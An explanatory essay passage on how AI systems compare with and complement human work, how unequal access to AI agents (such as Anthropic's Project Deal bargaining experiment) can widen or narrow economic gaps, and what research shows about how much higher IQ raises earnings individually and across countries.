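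In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents' independence is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

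About ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof that needed no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and the people with AI got further than the agents had. But they also had more time and a published solution to a related problem, so their result doesn't show how much better they did than agents would have done by then.

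Two results from 2 December allow a looser comparison. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and the company's researchers then confirmed it, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). On the same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. For that proof, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

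AI systems can therefore solve some famous problems with little human direction, but mathematicians still contribute to other results of similar importance. Nobody has published a test in which the same agents tried the same problem with and without human guidance, so the value of Pagano's guidance is unknown. People also still decide which problems deserve the effort. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argue that the aim of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. On that view, mathematicians would still have work to do even if AI systems could prove everything mathematicians can. Whether anyone would pay them to do it depends on how much universities and governments value human understanding.

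### Which human contributions last

In chess, people stayed useful longest when they had the most time. Teams of humans and computers still had a small advantage in 90-minute games 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, and Edwards was still winning correspondence games with human ideas 20 years after it. In games of a minute or less, the advantage disappeared much earlier. This suggests people will lose their value first in quick decisions, where they can do little more than accept or reject what the AI proposes.

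Other kinds of work may not follow the same timetable as chess. In the trials with written cases, doctors added nothing measurable to GPT-4's performance within about two years of its release. Chess engines improved over decades, while the language models used in these trials went from little medical ability to beating doctors on such cases in a few years. So a long period in which people and AI do best together is possible but not guaranteed.

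People are likely to remain useful for longer where they have information the AI lacks. A chess engine has the full position, but an AI system may have no information about what a customer would accept, how a patient looks or why a company abandoned the same plan last year. People keep this advantage only until someone records the information or gives the AI system a way to collect it. They can remain useful even longer in choosing goals, since better predictions don't determine what a person ought to want. But one person can set goals for many AI agents, so this work may not employ many people.

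A job can also disappear even though the person doing it still improves the result. The mixed teams of 2014 scored about 5.6 points per ten games against engines, where equal opponents would expect five. That may be worth the effort in a tournament with a $5,500 first prize. An employer would have to weigh a similarly small improvement against a full salary and the extra computing power that money could buy.

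## What happens when some people have better AI than others?

The argument that people will share AI systems' technology doesn't account for differences in which tools people have and how well they use them. Giving everyone the same AI could narrow or widen the differences between people, and those given better AI could gain at everyone else's expense.

### How the same tool can narrow or widen a gap

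*Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) compares a crane with a hammer. A weak person and a strong person can lift similar weights with a crane, but the strong person gets more out of a hammer because they can swing it faster and for longer.

Computers seem to have widened some gaps between people and narrowed others. In British data on people born between 1940 and 1984, graduates pulled further ahead of school leavers with similar cognitive ability as computers spread. But among people with the same education, the productivity gap between those with high and low ability narrowed. Other social changes in those decades may explain part of this. Bigoni and colleagues consider the evidence on AI "fragmentary and inconclusive".

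*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) explains the two effects by separating prediction, which is estimating how likely each outcome is, from judgement, which is deciding how much each outcome matters. If the best workers are better mainly at prediction, such as guessing what is wrong with a customer's software, AI can give other workers the same advantage. If they are better at recognising which suggestions are worth acting on, AI widens their lead by giving them more good suggestions to choose from.

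In a second paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), they turn a similar idea into a formal model. A person improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round they spot a possible improvement with probability γ, and carrying it out brings a net benefit *M*. The work ends the first time they fail to spot one. The expected total benefit is:

*V* = γ × *M* / (1 − γ)

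Someone who spots an improvement half the time can expect a total of *M*, while someone who spots one 80% of the time can expect 4*M*. A tool raises *M* and makes skill at carrying out improvements matter less, but people still have to spot them.

Suppose a skilled worker gains 8 from each improvement but spots them only half the time, while a perceptive worker gains 1 from each but spots them 80% of the time. Both can let a tool make the improvement when the tool would do it better.

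| Gain per improvement with the tool | Skilled worker's total | Perceptive worker's total |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 |

A mediocre tool closes the gap between the two workers, and a better one puts the perceptive worker ahead by more than the original gap. Once both workers rely on the tool, further progress doubles both totals. The perceptive worker's absolute lead keeps growing, but the ratio stays at four to one, so neither worker's share changes.

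In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) model workers who choose which tasks to delegate. They found that in many versions of the model, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. So an experiment with one generation of AI may not predict how the next will affect inequality.

### Where AI has helped weaker workers most

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 human support agents at a large software company, which piloted an AI assistant in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The increase was 36% for the least skilled fifth,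 while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

The assistant had learned from past chats, so it could pass on the best agents' methods to everyone else. Several findings support this explanation. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. They also kept some of their improvement when the assistant was down, which suggests they had learned from it.

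This made the agents more equal, but the best agents' knowledge had become part of a tool that someone else owned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for data that captures their knowledge. They had no wage data, so their study can't show whether the weaker agents earned more or the stronger ones less.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested a similar assistant on 5,940 new support agents in early 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that the average customer rating of the lowest-rated fifth of agents rose from 2.2 to 3.0 out of 5 once they had the assistant. The rating of the top fifth fell from 4.0 to 3.8, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. A comparison with agents who had no assistant confirmed both effects. The top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other chats,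 so customers waited longer for replies. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the trial doesn't show how the assistant would affect experts.

Support agents at one company have fairly similar abilities, because the company selected them. To compare people who differ more, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem and write up the answer. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI, and the gap among those who had used the assistant was 0.20.

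Participants who used the assistant heavily did well on the main task even if they put in little effort. When the AI does most of the work, people's results become more equal, and an employer has less reason to pay much for any of them. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) offers some evidence that this affects pay. It found that education raised wages less where work was more exposed to generative AI. The proposed explanation is that AI lets more people do work that used to require advanced skills, and their competition lowers pay at the top. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

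### Where AI has helped stronger workers most

Running a small business involves more open-ended decisions than answering a support request. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group of them a business adviser based on GPT-4. In the final version of the paper, they report no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But the adviser made business owners who had been doing poorly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If a successful owner had earned twice as much as a struggling one, these effects would have raised the ratio to about 2.6.

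The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues conclude that the struggling owners lacked the judgement to reject generic or misleading suggestions. If so, a more reliable adviser might reduce their losses, because it would give them less bad advice to reject. The estimates for the two groups are less certain than an average effect would be, particularly the gain among successful owners.

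Other studies have found results similar to the Kenyan one. Agrawal and colleagues report that generative AI made stronger debaters at a university competition 12% more likely to win but made little difference to weaker ones. Cruces and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that the gains among more than 160,000 software developers went mainly to the experienced ones.

The difference between prediction and judgement explains much of this pattern. An AI assistant can give a support agent a good reply to a particular question, but business owners and debaters need judgement to choose among many plausible plans or arguments. Programming fits this explanation less well, because other experiments with coding assistants found that less experienced developers gained most. The effect may depend on which programming tasks people do and how they use the AI.

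All these studies concern people who use AI as an assistant. If an agent handles the whole job, a weaker worker may have no work left for the AI to improve. For this reason, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, doubt that the equalising effect would continue if agents replaced assistants.

### A market with unequal agents

An agent that bargains for its user can make that user richer directly at someone else's expense. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this on 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

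Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know how the markets differed. They exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

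| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but possibly due to chance |

The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so these differences were substantial. In the all-Opus market that led to real exchanges, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, worth about $58 in sales and $58 in purchases. Someone who traded that much while represented by Haiku instead of Opus would have lost about $14 through worse prices alone. Some differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

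The volunteers didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A buyer who pays $14 for something they value at $20 has reason to be pleased, and doesn't find out that a better agent would have paid $12.

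Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or on how much buyers paid. Sellers who did this received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Anthropic notes that people's instructions did affect the results in Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), so clever prompting may work elsewhere.

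The volunteers all worked for one AI company and traded small sums with colleagues, so they had little reason to exploit one another, whereas a business could train its agent to do so. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, so they may overstate how much better Opus bargained if it was also better at finding good opportunities. The experiment is good evidence that a better model can get better prices, but we can't use it to estimate how large the advantage would be in a housing or job market.

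### Bargaining over cars, houses and other resources

Simulated markets can test larger sums, although no real money changes hands. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents based on nine language models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it received 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong buyers. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit could be much larger. A seller whose costs were 80% of the usual price would lose nearly half their profit if the price fell by 9.5%.

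Weak models also failed to follow their instructions more often. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test of six Qwen models of different sizes, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

Some of these models were already old in 2025, but newer ones also differ in bargaining skill. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. The stronger bargainers did about equally well whatever an item was worth. The weaker ones did better only on valuable items, where the range of prices acceptable to both sides was wide enough to make up for their mistakes. Even leading models sometimes accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal.

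The stronger agents don't seem to win through brilliant strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but didn't reliably use it to get a better deal, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. Better training might therefore fix many of the weaker agents' mistakes, but it might also teach the strongest agents to use information they currently waste, which could widen the gap.

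Which side has the better agent also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the seller's model affected the price much more than changing the buyer's. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) found that in 1,049 games where one agent asked for a resource that another held, the result depended mainly on the agent that received the request. If this holds in real markets, a mediocre agent might cost people little when they shop but more when they sell a house or negotiate their pay.

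### Who has the same technology?

Even when people have access to the same AI, many don't use it. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, cites US Census data showing that 77% of adults in households earning at least $150,000 had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% of those in households earning under $25,000. The economist Alex Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, contrasts such figures with experiments, in which researchers give everyone AI and usually train them to use it. An AI system that narrows the gap between people in an experiment can still widen it in practice if the better-off are much more likely to use the system.

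Some of the best AI isn't available to the public. Anthropic, for example, used an internal model to settle the invariant subspace problem. The value of such a head start depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company can use its models six months before anyone else. If the work AI does per dollar doubles every year, the company gets about 1.4 times as much for its money as its customers do. If it grows tenfold every year, the company gets about 3.2 times as much. The company can also take opportunities that exist only once, such as a patentable invention, before its customers can look for them.

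Even after a model is released, some people can afford to use more of it than others. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. A single agent would need about 100 years to work that many hours. At a hypothetical price of $1 per agent-hour, the attempt would have cost $880,000, so almost nobody could have afforded to repeat it, even with the same model.

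Adding agents doesn't always improve results proportionally. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, ten agents have a 9.6% chance and 100 have a 63% chance, but 1,000 do hardly better than 500. The benefit may run out sooner, because Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that very similar agents tend to repeat one another's work. They also expect cheap agents to be good enough for many everyday uses. Someone who needs help with a benefit form gains little from a thousand agents, but a company may gain a lot from having more agents than a competitor racing it to the same invention.

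The people who kept up with AI systems might therefore be mainly the staff and owners of a few AI companies, and customers who could pay for thousands of agents.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent and to certify agents so that people can choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. The Kenyan experiment suggests that a basic agent wouldn't be enough for people who can't judge its advice. Certification might help in a market like Project Deal's, where the volunteers couldn't tell that they had the weaker agent. But a large seller with a better agent would have little reason to agree to an equal match unless the law required it or enough customers refused to trade without one.

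## How much more do people with higher IQ earn?

Intelligence, like better AI, can give a person an advantage over others. Grace uses comparisons between people to argue that intelligence brings only modest gains. One comparison is an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The estimate comes from a single American survey, and other studies have found both weaker and stronger links between IQ and earnings. Some economists think a country gains far more from its people's abilities than the people themselves do.

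### Where the $6,000 to $18,500 comes from

The figure appears in an Ohio State University press release, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), about research by the economist Jay Zagorsky. He compared the 1980 Armed Forces Qualification Test scores of 7,403 Americans born between 1957 and 1964 with the finances they reported in 2004. The test covers vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and mathematics. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, so a 30-point difference corresponds to $6,060 to $18,480 a year.

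The published paper, Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007), has a slightly higher minimum. It reports $234 to $616 per IQ point after holding a variety of other factors constant, so the gap for 30 points starts at about $7,000. Those factors included race, education, job status and smoking, according to Scientific American's *A Wealth of Smarts Does Not Guarantee Actual Wealth*, and divorce and inheritance, according to Aho (2007). Both ends of the range are averages, and individual incomes varied far more. Aho also notes that only about 170 people in a sample of this size would have an IQ of 130 or above, so the estimate for that group depends mostly on the trend among people with lower scores.

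The median full-time worker in the United States earned about $33,000 in 2004, so a gap of $7,000 to $18,500 was 21% to 56% of typical pay, or 0.7% to 1.9% per IQ point. Zagorsky's participants were in their forties, when people usually earn more than the median, so the true percentages were probably a little lower. Prices have risen by roughly 75% since 2004, so the gap is about $12,000 to $32,000 in today's money.

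Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable link between IQ and wealth. The typical participant with an IQ of 105 had a net worth of $83,918, compared with $71,445 for an IQ of 110. People with above-average scores were about three times as likely as the rest to have a high income, but only 1.2 times as likely to have a high net worth. Zagorsky suspected people with higher scores saved less. An economist whom Aho interviewed suggested some of them had less reason to save because they had good pensions.

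This is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence doesn't help people become rich. Zagorsky compared people in similar circumstances, including similar education. Each extra year of education beyond a certain point went with more than $2,200 of extra net worth, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), so if intelligence helps people stay in education, the comparison leaves out that part of its effect. The participants were also in mid-career, so differences in saving had built up for only about 20 years.

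### How strong is the link?

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of studies that tested people's intelligence and recorded their education, occupation or income later in life. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.23 with income and 0.56 with education, according to RIOT IQ's *Does High IQ Actually Correlate With Higher Salary After Age 30?* (2026). Strenze called intelligence a powerful predictor of success, but not an overwhelmingly better one than parents' social position or school grades.

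Three analyses of the survey that Zagorsky used found stronger correlations. *Smart and rich?*, a figure in a Macmillan textbook, shows a correlation of 0.30 in his own data. *Income Inequality and IQ* (Murray, 1998) found 0.37 for earnings in 1993. *Can Intelligence Predict Income?*, by the sociologist Nicholas Wolfinger for the Institute for Family Studies, found 0.46 among parents, using each family's median income over 26 rounds of interviews.

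| Analysis | Income measured | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Typical income rank at IQ 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strenze | Various, many studies | 0.23 | 5% | 68th percentile |
| Zagorsky | 2004 income | 0.30 | 9% | 73rd percentile |
| Murray | 1993 earnings | 0.37 | 14% | 77th percentile |
| Wolfinger | Median family income, 26 rounds | 0.46 | 21% | 82nd percentile |

The last column assumes that income follows a bell curve when converted to a suitable scale. Someone with an IQ of 130 outscores about 98% of people, but by these figures would typically out-earn only 68% to 82% of them. Wolfinger's correlation is probably the highest partly because a one-time bonus or a few months without work has less effect on a median over many years. Married people also tend to have partners with similar education, which would strengthen the correlation between IQ and family income.

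Even with a correlation of this size, pay can differ greatly between high and low scorers. In Murray's data, median earnings in 1993, when the people studied were between 28 and 36 years old, were $36,000 for the top tenth of scorers, $21,000 for the middle half and $7,500 for the bottom tenth. Each additional IQ point was associated with $462 more a year, after controlling only for the parents' income, education and occupation. This is about $600 in 2004 dollars, close to the top of Zagorsky's range.

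If each IQ point raises earnings by a fixed percentage, a symmetrical bell curve of IQ scores produces a long tail of very high earnings. Economists once doubted that ability could explain why incomes are so unequal, because earnings have this long tail and IQ scores don't. *Skill vs Education Types of Labour Mismatch and Their Association with Earnings* (2026) cites the economist Jacob Mincer, who made this argument in 1958.

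*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) uses such a formula to estimate the value of an IQ point:

earnings = *A* × *e*^(*c* × IQ)

Here *A* sets the general level of pay and *c* is approximately the proportional gain per point. Both are fitted to the mean and median household income in the United States. The mean is roughly 1.4 times the median, which implies that each point adds about 5.6%. Someone with an IQ of 130 would then earn five times as much as someone with an IQ of 100. This is far more than in any of the surveys, because IQ is the only source of income differences in the model. With the same spread of incomes and a correlation of 0.3, each point would add about 1.6%, and 30 points would add 64%.

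### What the estimates leave out

IQ tests measure ability imperfectly. A person might score 112 one day and 107 on another, and these random errors make the link with earnings look weaker than it is:

measured effect per point = true effect per point × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If it were 0.8 and the true effect were 1.5% higher earnings per IQ point, a study would find 1.2%. This calculation applies when the study compares only scores and earnings. If it also controls for education, measurement error can shrink the estimate by a larger proportion, because years of education capture some of the ability the test missed.

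Education affects how we should interpret these estimates more than test error does. Suppose a high score helps someone get into medical school and become a doctor. A study that compares doctors only with other doctors will miss most of the score's effect on their income. Wolfinger estimates that about half of the link between test scores and family income runs through education. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, used scores from age ten, before people had made choices about their education, and found that most of the return to ability came through education. Studies that hold education constant, as Zagorsky's does, can therefore understate the total effect of ability by about half.

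Education may become a less important link between IQ and earnings. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* found that, among Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1991, ability and education were less closely linked in later generations. If more people of average ability go to university, a degree is a weaker sign of ability.

The effect of ability also takes time to appear. *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories* (2026) followed people for 25 years after they graduated and ranked them by an index of genetic variants associated with more education. People near the top and bottom of the ranking earned almost the same at first. Over the whole period, those at the 90th percentile earned €40,759 more than those at the 10th, a gap of 13%. The index predicted income only among people with a university-level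 education. It isn't a measure of IQ, and its link to income may partly reflect which subjects people chose to study.

People also use their abilities to get things other than money. Murray notes that American professors come almost entirely from the top tenth of the IQ distribution but earn only professors' salaries. When Zagorsky asked why clever people weren't wealthier, colleagues told him they already felt incredibly wealthy because they worked few hours and chose their own projects. Estimates based on pay don't include these benefits of intelligence.

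Confidence can also affect what people earn, by leading them to attempt harder work. In an experiment in *Choosing Complexity* (2026), participants chose between simpler and more complex tasks, with pay that depended on whether they succeeded. People who did better on Raven's matrices, a common test of reasoning with patterns, earned more. But among people with the same score, the overconfident chose complex tasks more often, and in one of the two pairs of tasks they also earned more.

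### Comparing brothers and sisters

Researchers can rule out much of the influence of parents' wealth by comparing siblings who grew up in the same home. Murray compared 1,074 pairs of siblings in which one had an IQ between about 90 and 109 and the other scored above or below that range. Siblings in the top tenth of scorers had 1.9 more years of education than their brother or sister in the middle range, and siblings in the bottom tenth had 1.6 fewer. Among siblings in the top tenth whose brother or sister in the middle range had no degree, 59% had one.

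Murray had earlier co-written *The Bell Curve*, a widely disputed book which argued that IQ matters more than parents' social position for success in life. *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve* (Korenman and Winship, 1995) tested that argument by comparing siblings from the same survey. The estimated effects of IQ on adults' outcomes hardly changed, so family background did not explain them. But the book had measured family background crudely, and after using better measures, Korenman and Winship concluded that background mattered at least as much as IQ.

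Even siblings can differ in traits such as health and determination, and either could raise both test scores and later pay. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found that Finnish conscripts' scores on cognitive and personality tests had a correlation of 0.41, and that earnings rose in a very similar way with both. Some of the apparent benefit of intelligence may therefore come from traits such as self-confidence and motivation.

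### Does ability still matter among top earners?

Sweden, Finland and Norway gave almost all young men an ability test for military service, and researchers can link the scores to official records of their later income. The linked data include many more high earners than a survey can, but they cover only men, and incomes in these countries are less unequal than in the United States.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied about 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, where it was one standard deviation above the average for all the men. It then stopped rising, and the best-paid 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues think family advantages and luck determine who gets the highest pay.

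Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a mathematical model in which an early success makes later success more likely, so small differences in luck grow. Suppose 10,000 people have good ability and a 1% chance of an extremely high income, while 200 people have exceptional ability and a 5% chance. About 100 people from the larger group and ten from the smaller one will succeed. Only about one in 11 top earners will be exceptionally able, even though exceptional ability makes success five times as likely.

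The example also shows why the Swedish result doesn't prove that extra ability is worthless above a certain level. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people with a given income, but to find out what ability is worth, one has to measure the average income of people with a given ability.

Terviö did both with the records of 336,000 Finnish men and found no levelling off in either case. Men in the top 1% of earners ranked on average at the 80th percentile on the test, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the same pattern among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Ability rose most steeply among the highest earners, and almost none of them had the lowest test scores.

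Nobody has fully explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö suggests that the countries may classify business owners' income differently, since owners can sometimes take profits as capital income instead of wages. VoxEU's *The ability gradient in tax responsiveness* supports this idea, reporting that able business owners in Sweden shift their income in response to taxes more than others do. If the cleverest owners pay themselves modest wages, a study of wages will miss some of the most successful people. But excluding business income made little difference in Finland. Terviö also wonders whether some future top earners in Sweden tried less hard on the test.

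An anonymous blog post, *IQ & Income*, proposes career stage as the explanation. It re-examines the Swedish results for men 2, 10 and 20 years into their careers and suggests that, after 20 years, ability was still rising with income among top earners. The differences are small and were read by eye from a published chart.

The studies disagree less about how able top earners are. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) presents the Finnish and Norwegian results as similar to its author's claim that top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. But the top 1% of earners in those countries scored on average only one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above median earners, and many people with ordinary incomes score as high.

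High pay can also come from working in the right industry. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm and colleagues used Swedish records to examine why pay had risen so much faster in finance than elsewhere. They found no evidence that finance workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top, and concluded that these workers were capturing a growing share of the industry's profits.

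### People with very high scores

The military tests reveal little about differences between very able people. The Swedish and Finnish forces summarise the results on a nine-point scale whose top score is meant for the best 4%, so men with IQs of 127 and 160 could both get a nine.

Terviö avoided this problem by using the detailed Finnish scores. Earnings rose almost steadily with ability between the 15th and 90th percentiles, and somewhat faster near the top. Men in the top 1% of scores were among the country's top 1% of wage earners in 11% of the years he observed, roughly ten times the rate for all wage earners. The average earnings figures probably understate the gain at the top, because the records replace each of the highest wages with a typical value for the top 1%.

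People with higher scores are also more likely to become inventors. Terviö cites research in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a reasoning test did so, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed nearly 2,000 Americans who had scored in the top 1% at age 13. Differences in score within this group still predicted who would earn a doctorate, a high income or a patent 20 years later.

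Pay is a poor measure of what inventors contribute, because customers and competitors get much of the benefit. If an engineer's idea saves other companies $10 million and earns the engineer a $20,000 bonus, only the bonus shows up in a study of earnings. The most able people may therefore add more to an economy than their incomes suggest, without gaining a larger share of it.

### Politicians and chief executives

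Economic influence also comes from holding powerful positions. Grace writes that elected representatives are smarter than average, but that their scores follow only "a slightly shifted curve". Swedish records are broadly consistent with this. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared local and national politicians with the whole population and found that the politicians scored significantly higher on average, even after accounting for family background.

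Chief executives also score above average on cognitive tests, but few are exceptional. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used test results from more than a million Swedish men. The median head of a large company ranked in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. About one Swedish man in six therefore scored at least as high as him on cognitive ability, but only a tiny fraction ran a large company.

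Among people who already have prestigious jobs, ability seems to make little further difference to status. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their measured ability. But these jobs usually require a lot of education, and so probably above-average ability.

Able people also have more political influence. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom and Seim, 2014) cites research showing that they are more likely to vote and to take leadership positions. In the paper's own Swedish survey, people who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive ability wanted less income redistribution, by five points on a 0–100 scale. If able people vote more and favour lower taxes on high incomes, they may protect their share of income through politics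 as well as work.

### Why the link may be stronger between countries

Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, studied immigrants in the United States. For each extra point in the average IQ of their home country, immigrants earned about 1% more, similar to the effect of a person's own IQ in many studies. But when Jones and Schneider compared the countries themselves, each extra point went with about 6% higher income per person. The difference grows quickly with the size of the gap:

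| Gap in IQ | Income ratio at 1% per point | Income ratio at 6% per point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| 15 points | 1.16 | 2.40 |
| 30 points | 1.35 | 5.74 |

If both figures measured the effect of intelligence, most of the benefit of a person's ability would go to other people in the same country, which economists call a spillover. Someone with an IQ of 100 would earn about 60% more in a country with an average IQ of 100 than in one with an average of 90.

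In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones suggests four reasons why countries with higher average IQ are more productive. People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for buildings and machines that make other workers more productive. They cooperate more in experiments where each player could gain by cheating, which may make business and government more honest. They are more likely to support policies that favour markets, which Jones thinks help growth. They can also operate complicated production processes that a single mistake would ruin.

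Suppose a product needs ten steps, each done by a different worker, and one error makes it worthless. If every worker gets their step right 90% of the time, 35% of the products will work, and at 95%, 60% will. Improving all ten workers this way raises output by about 70%, but improving only one raises it by less than 6%.

This raises the question of why less skilled workers in rich countries don't earn far less than their more skilled neighbours. Jones (2013) proposes in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* that they can do jobs where mistakes do little damage, such as cutting hair or painting houses. As long as some skilled people also do these jobs, competition keeps pay in those jobs close to what skilled people could earn in other work.

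### Can we trust the figures for national IQ?

The comparison between countries depends on much worse data than the Scandinavian registers. *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, is the best-known collection. It has test results for 81 countries and estimates the averages for another 104 from neighbouring countries. Many of the results came from small groups that didn't represent the population. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities.

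The choice of studies also affected the results. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas, 2010) put it at about 82. Even that figure is uncertain, because Western tests may not measure the same abilities in people who have had little schooling or no practice with such tests. The anthropologist Sear (2022) reviewed a later version of the collection and concluded that such figures are not accurate or comparable enough to use.

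Correcting these errors could make the 6% larger. Suppose one country is 5.74 times as rich as another, and its people score 30 points higher. If the poorer country's true average is 12 points higher than measured, the gap is only 18 points, and the same difference in income works out to about 10% per point. An estimate that changes this much when the test data are corrected is not a reliable guide to how intelligence affects income.

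Even accurate scores wouldn't show that higher IQ makes countries richer, because rich countries can afford better food, healthcare and schools, all of which can raise test scores. In the United States, average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the 20th century. If each point raised income by the full 6%, that alone would have increased income per person by 19% a decade. Actual growth was roughly 22%, which would leave almost none to come from new technology and investment. Either the higher scores didn't reflect an equal gain in useful ability, or much of the 6% has other causes.

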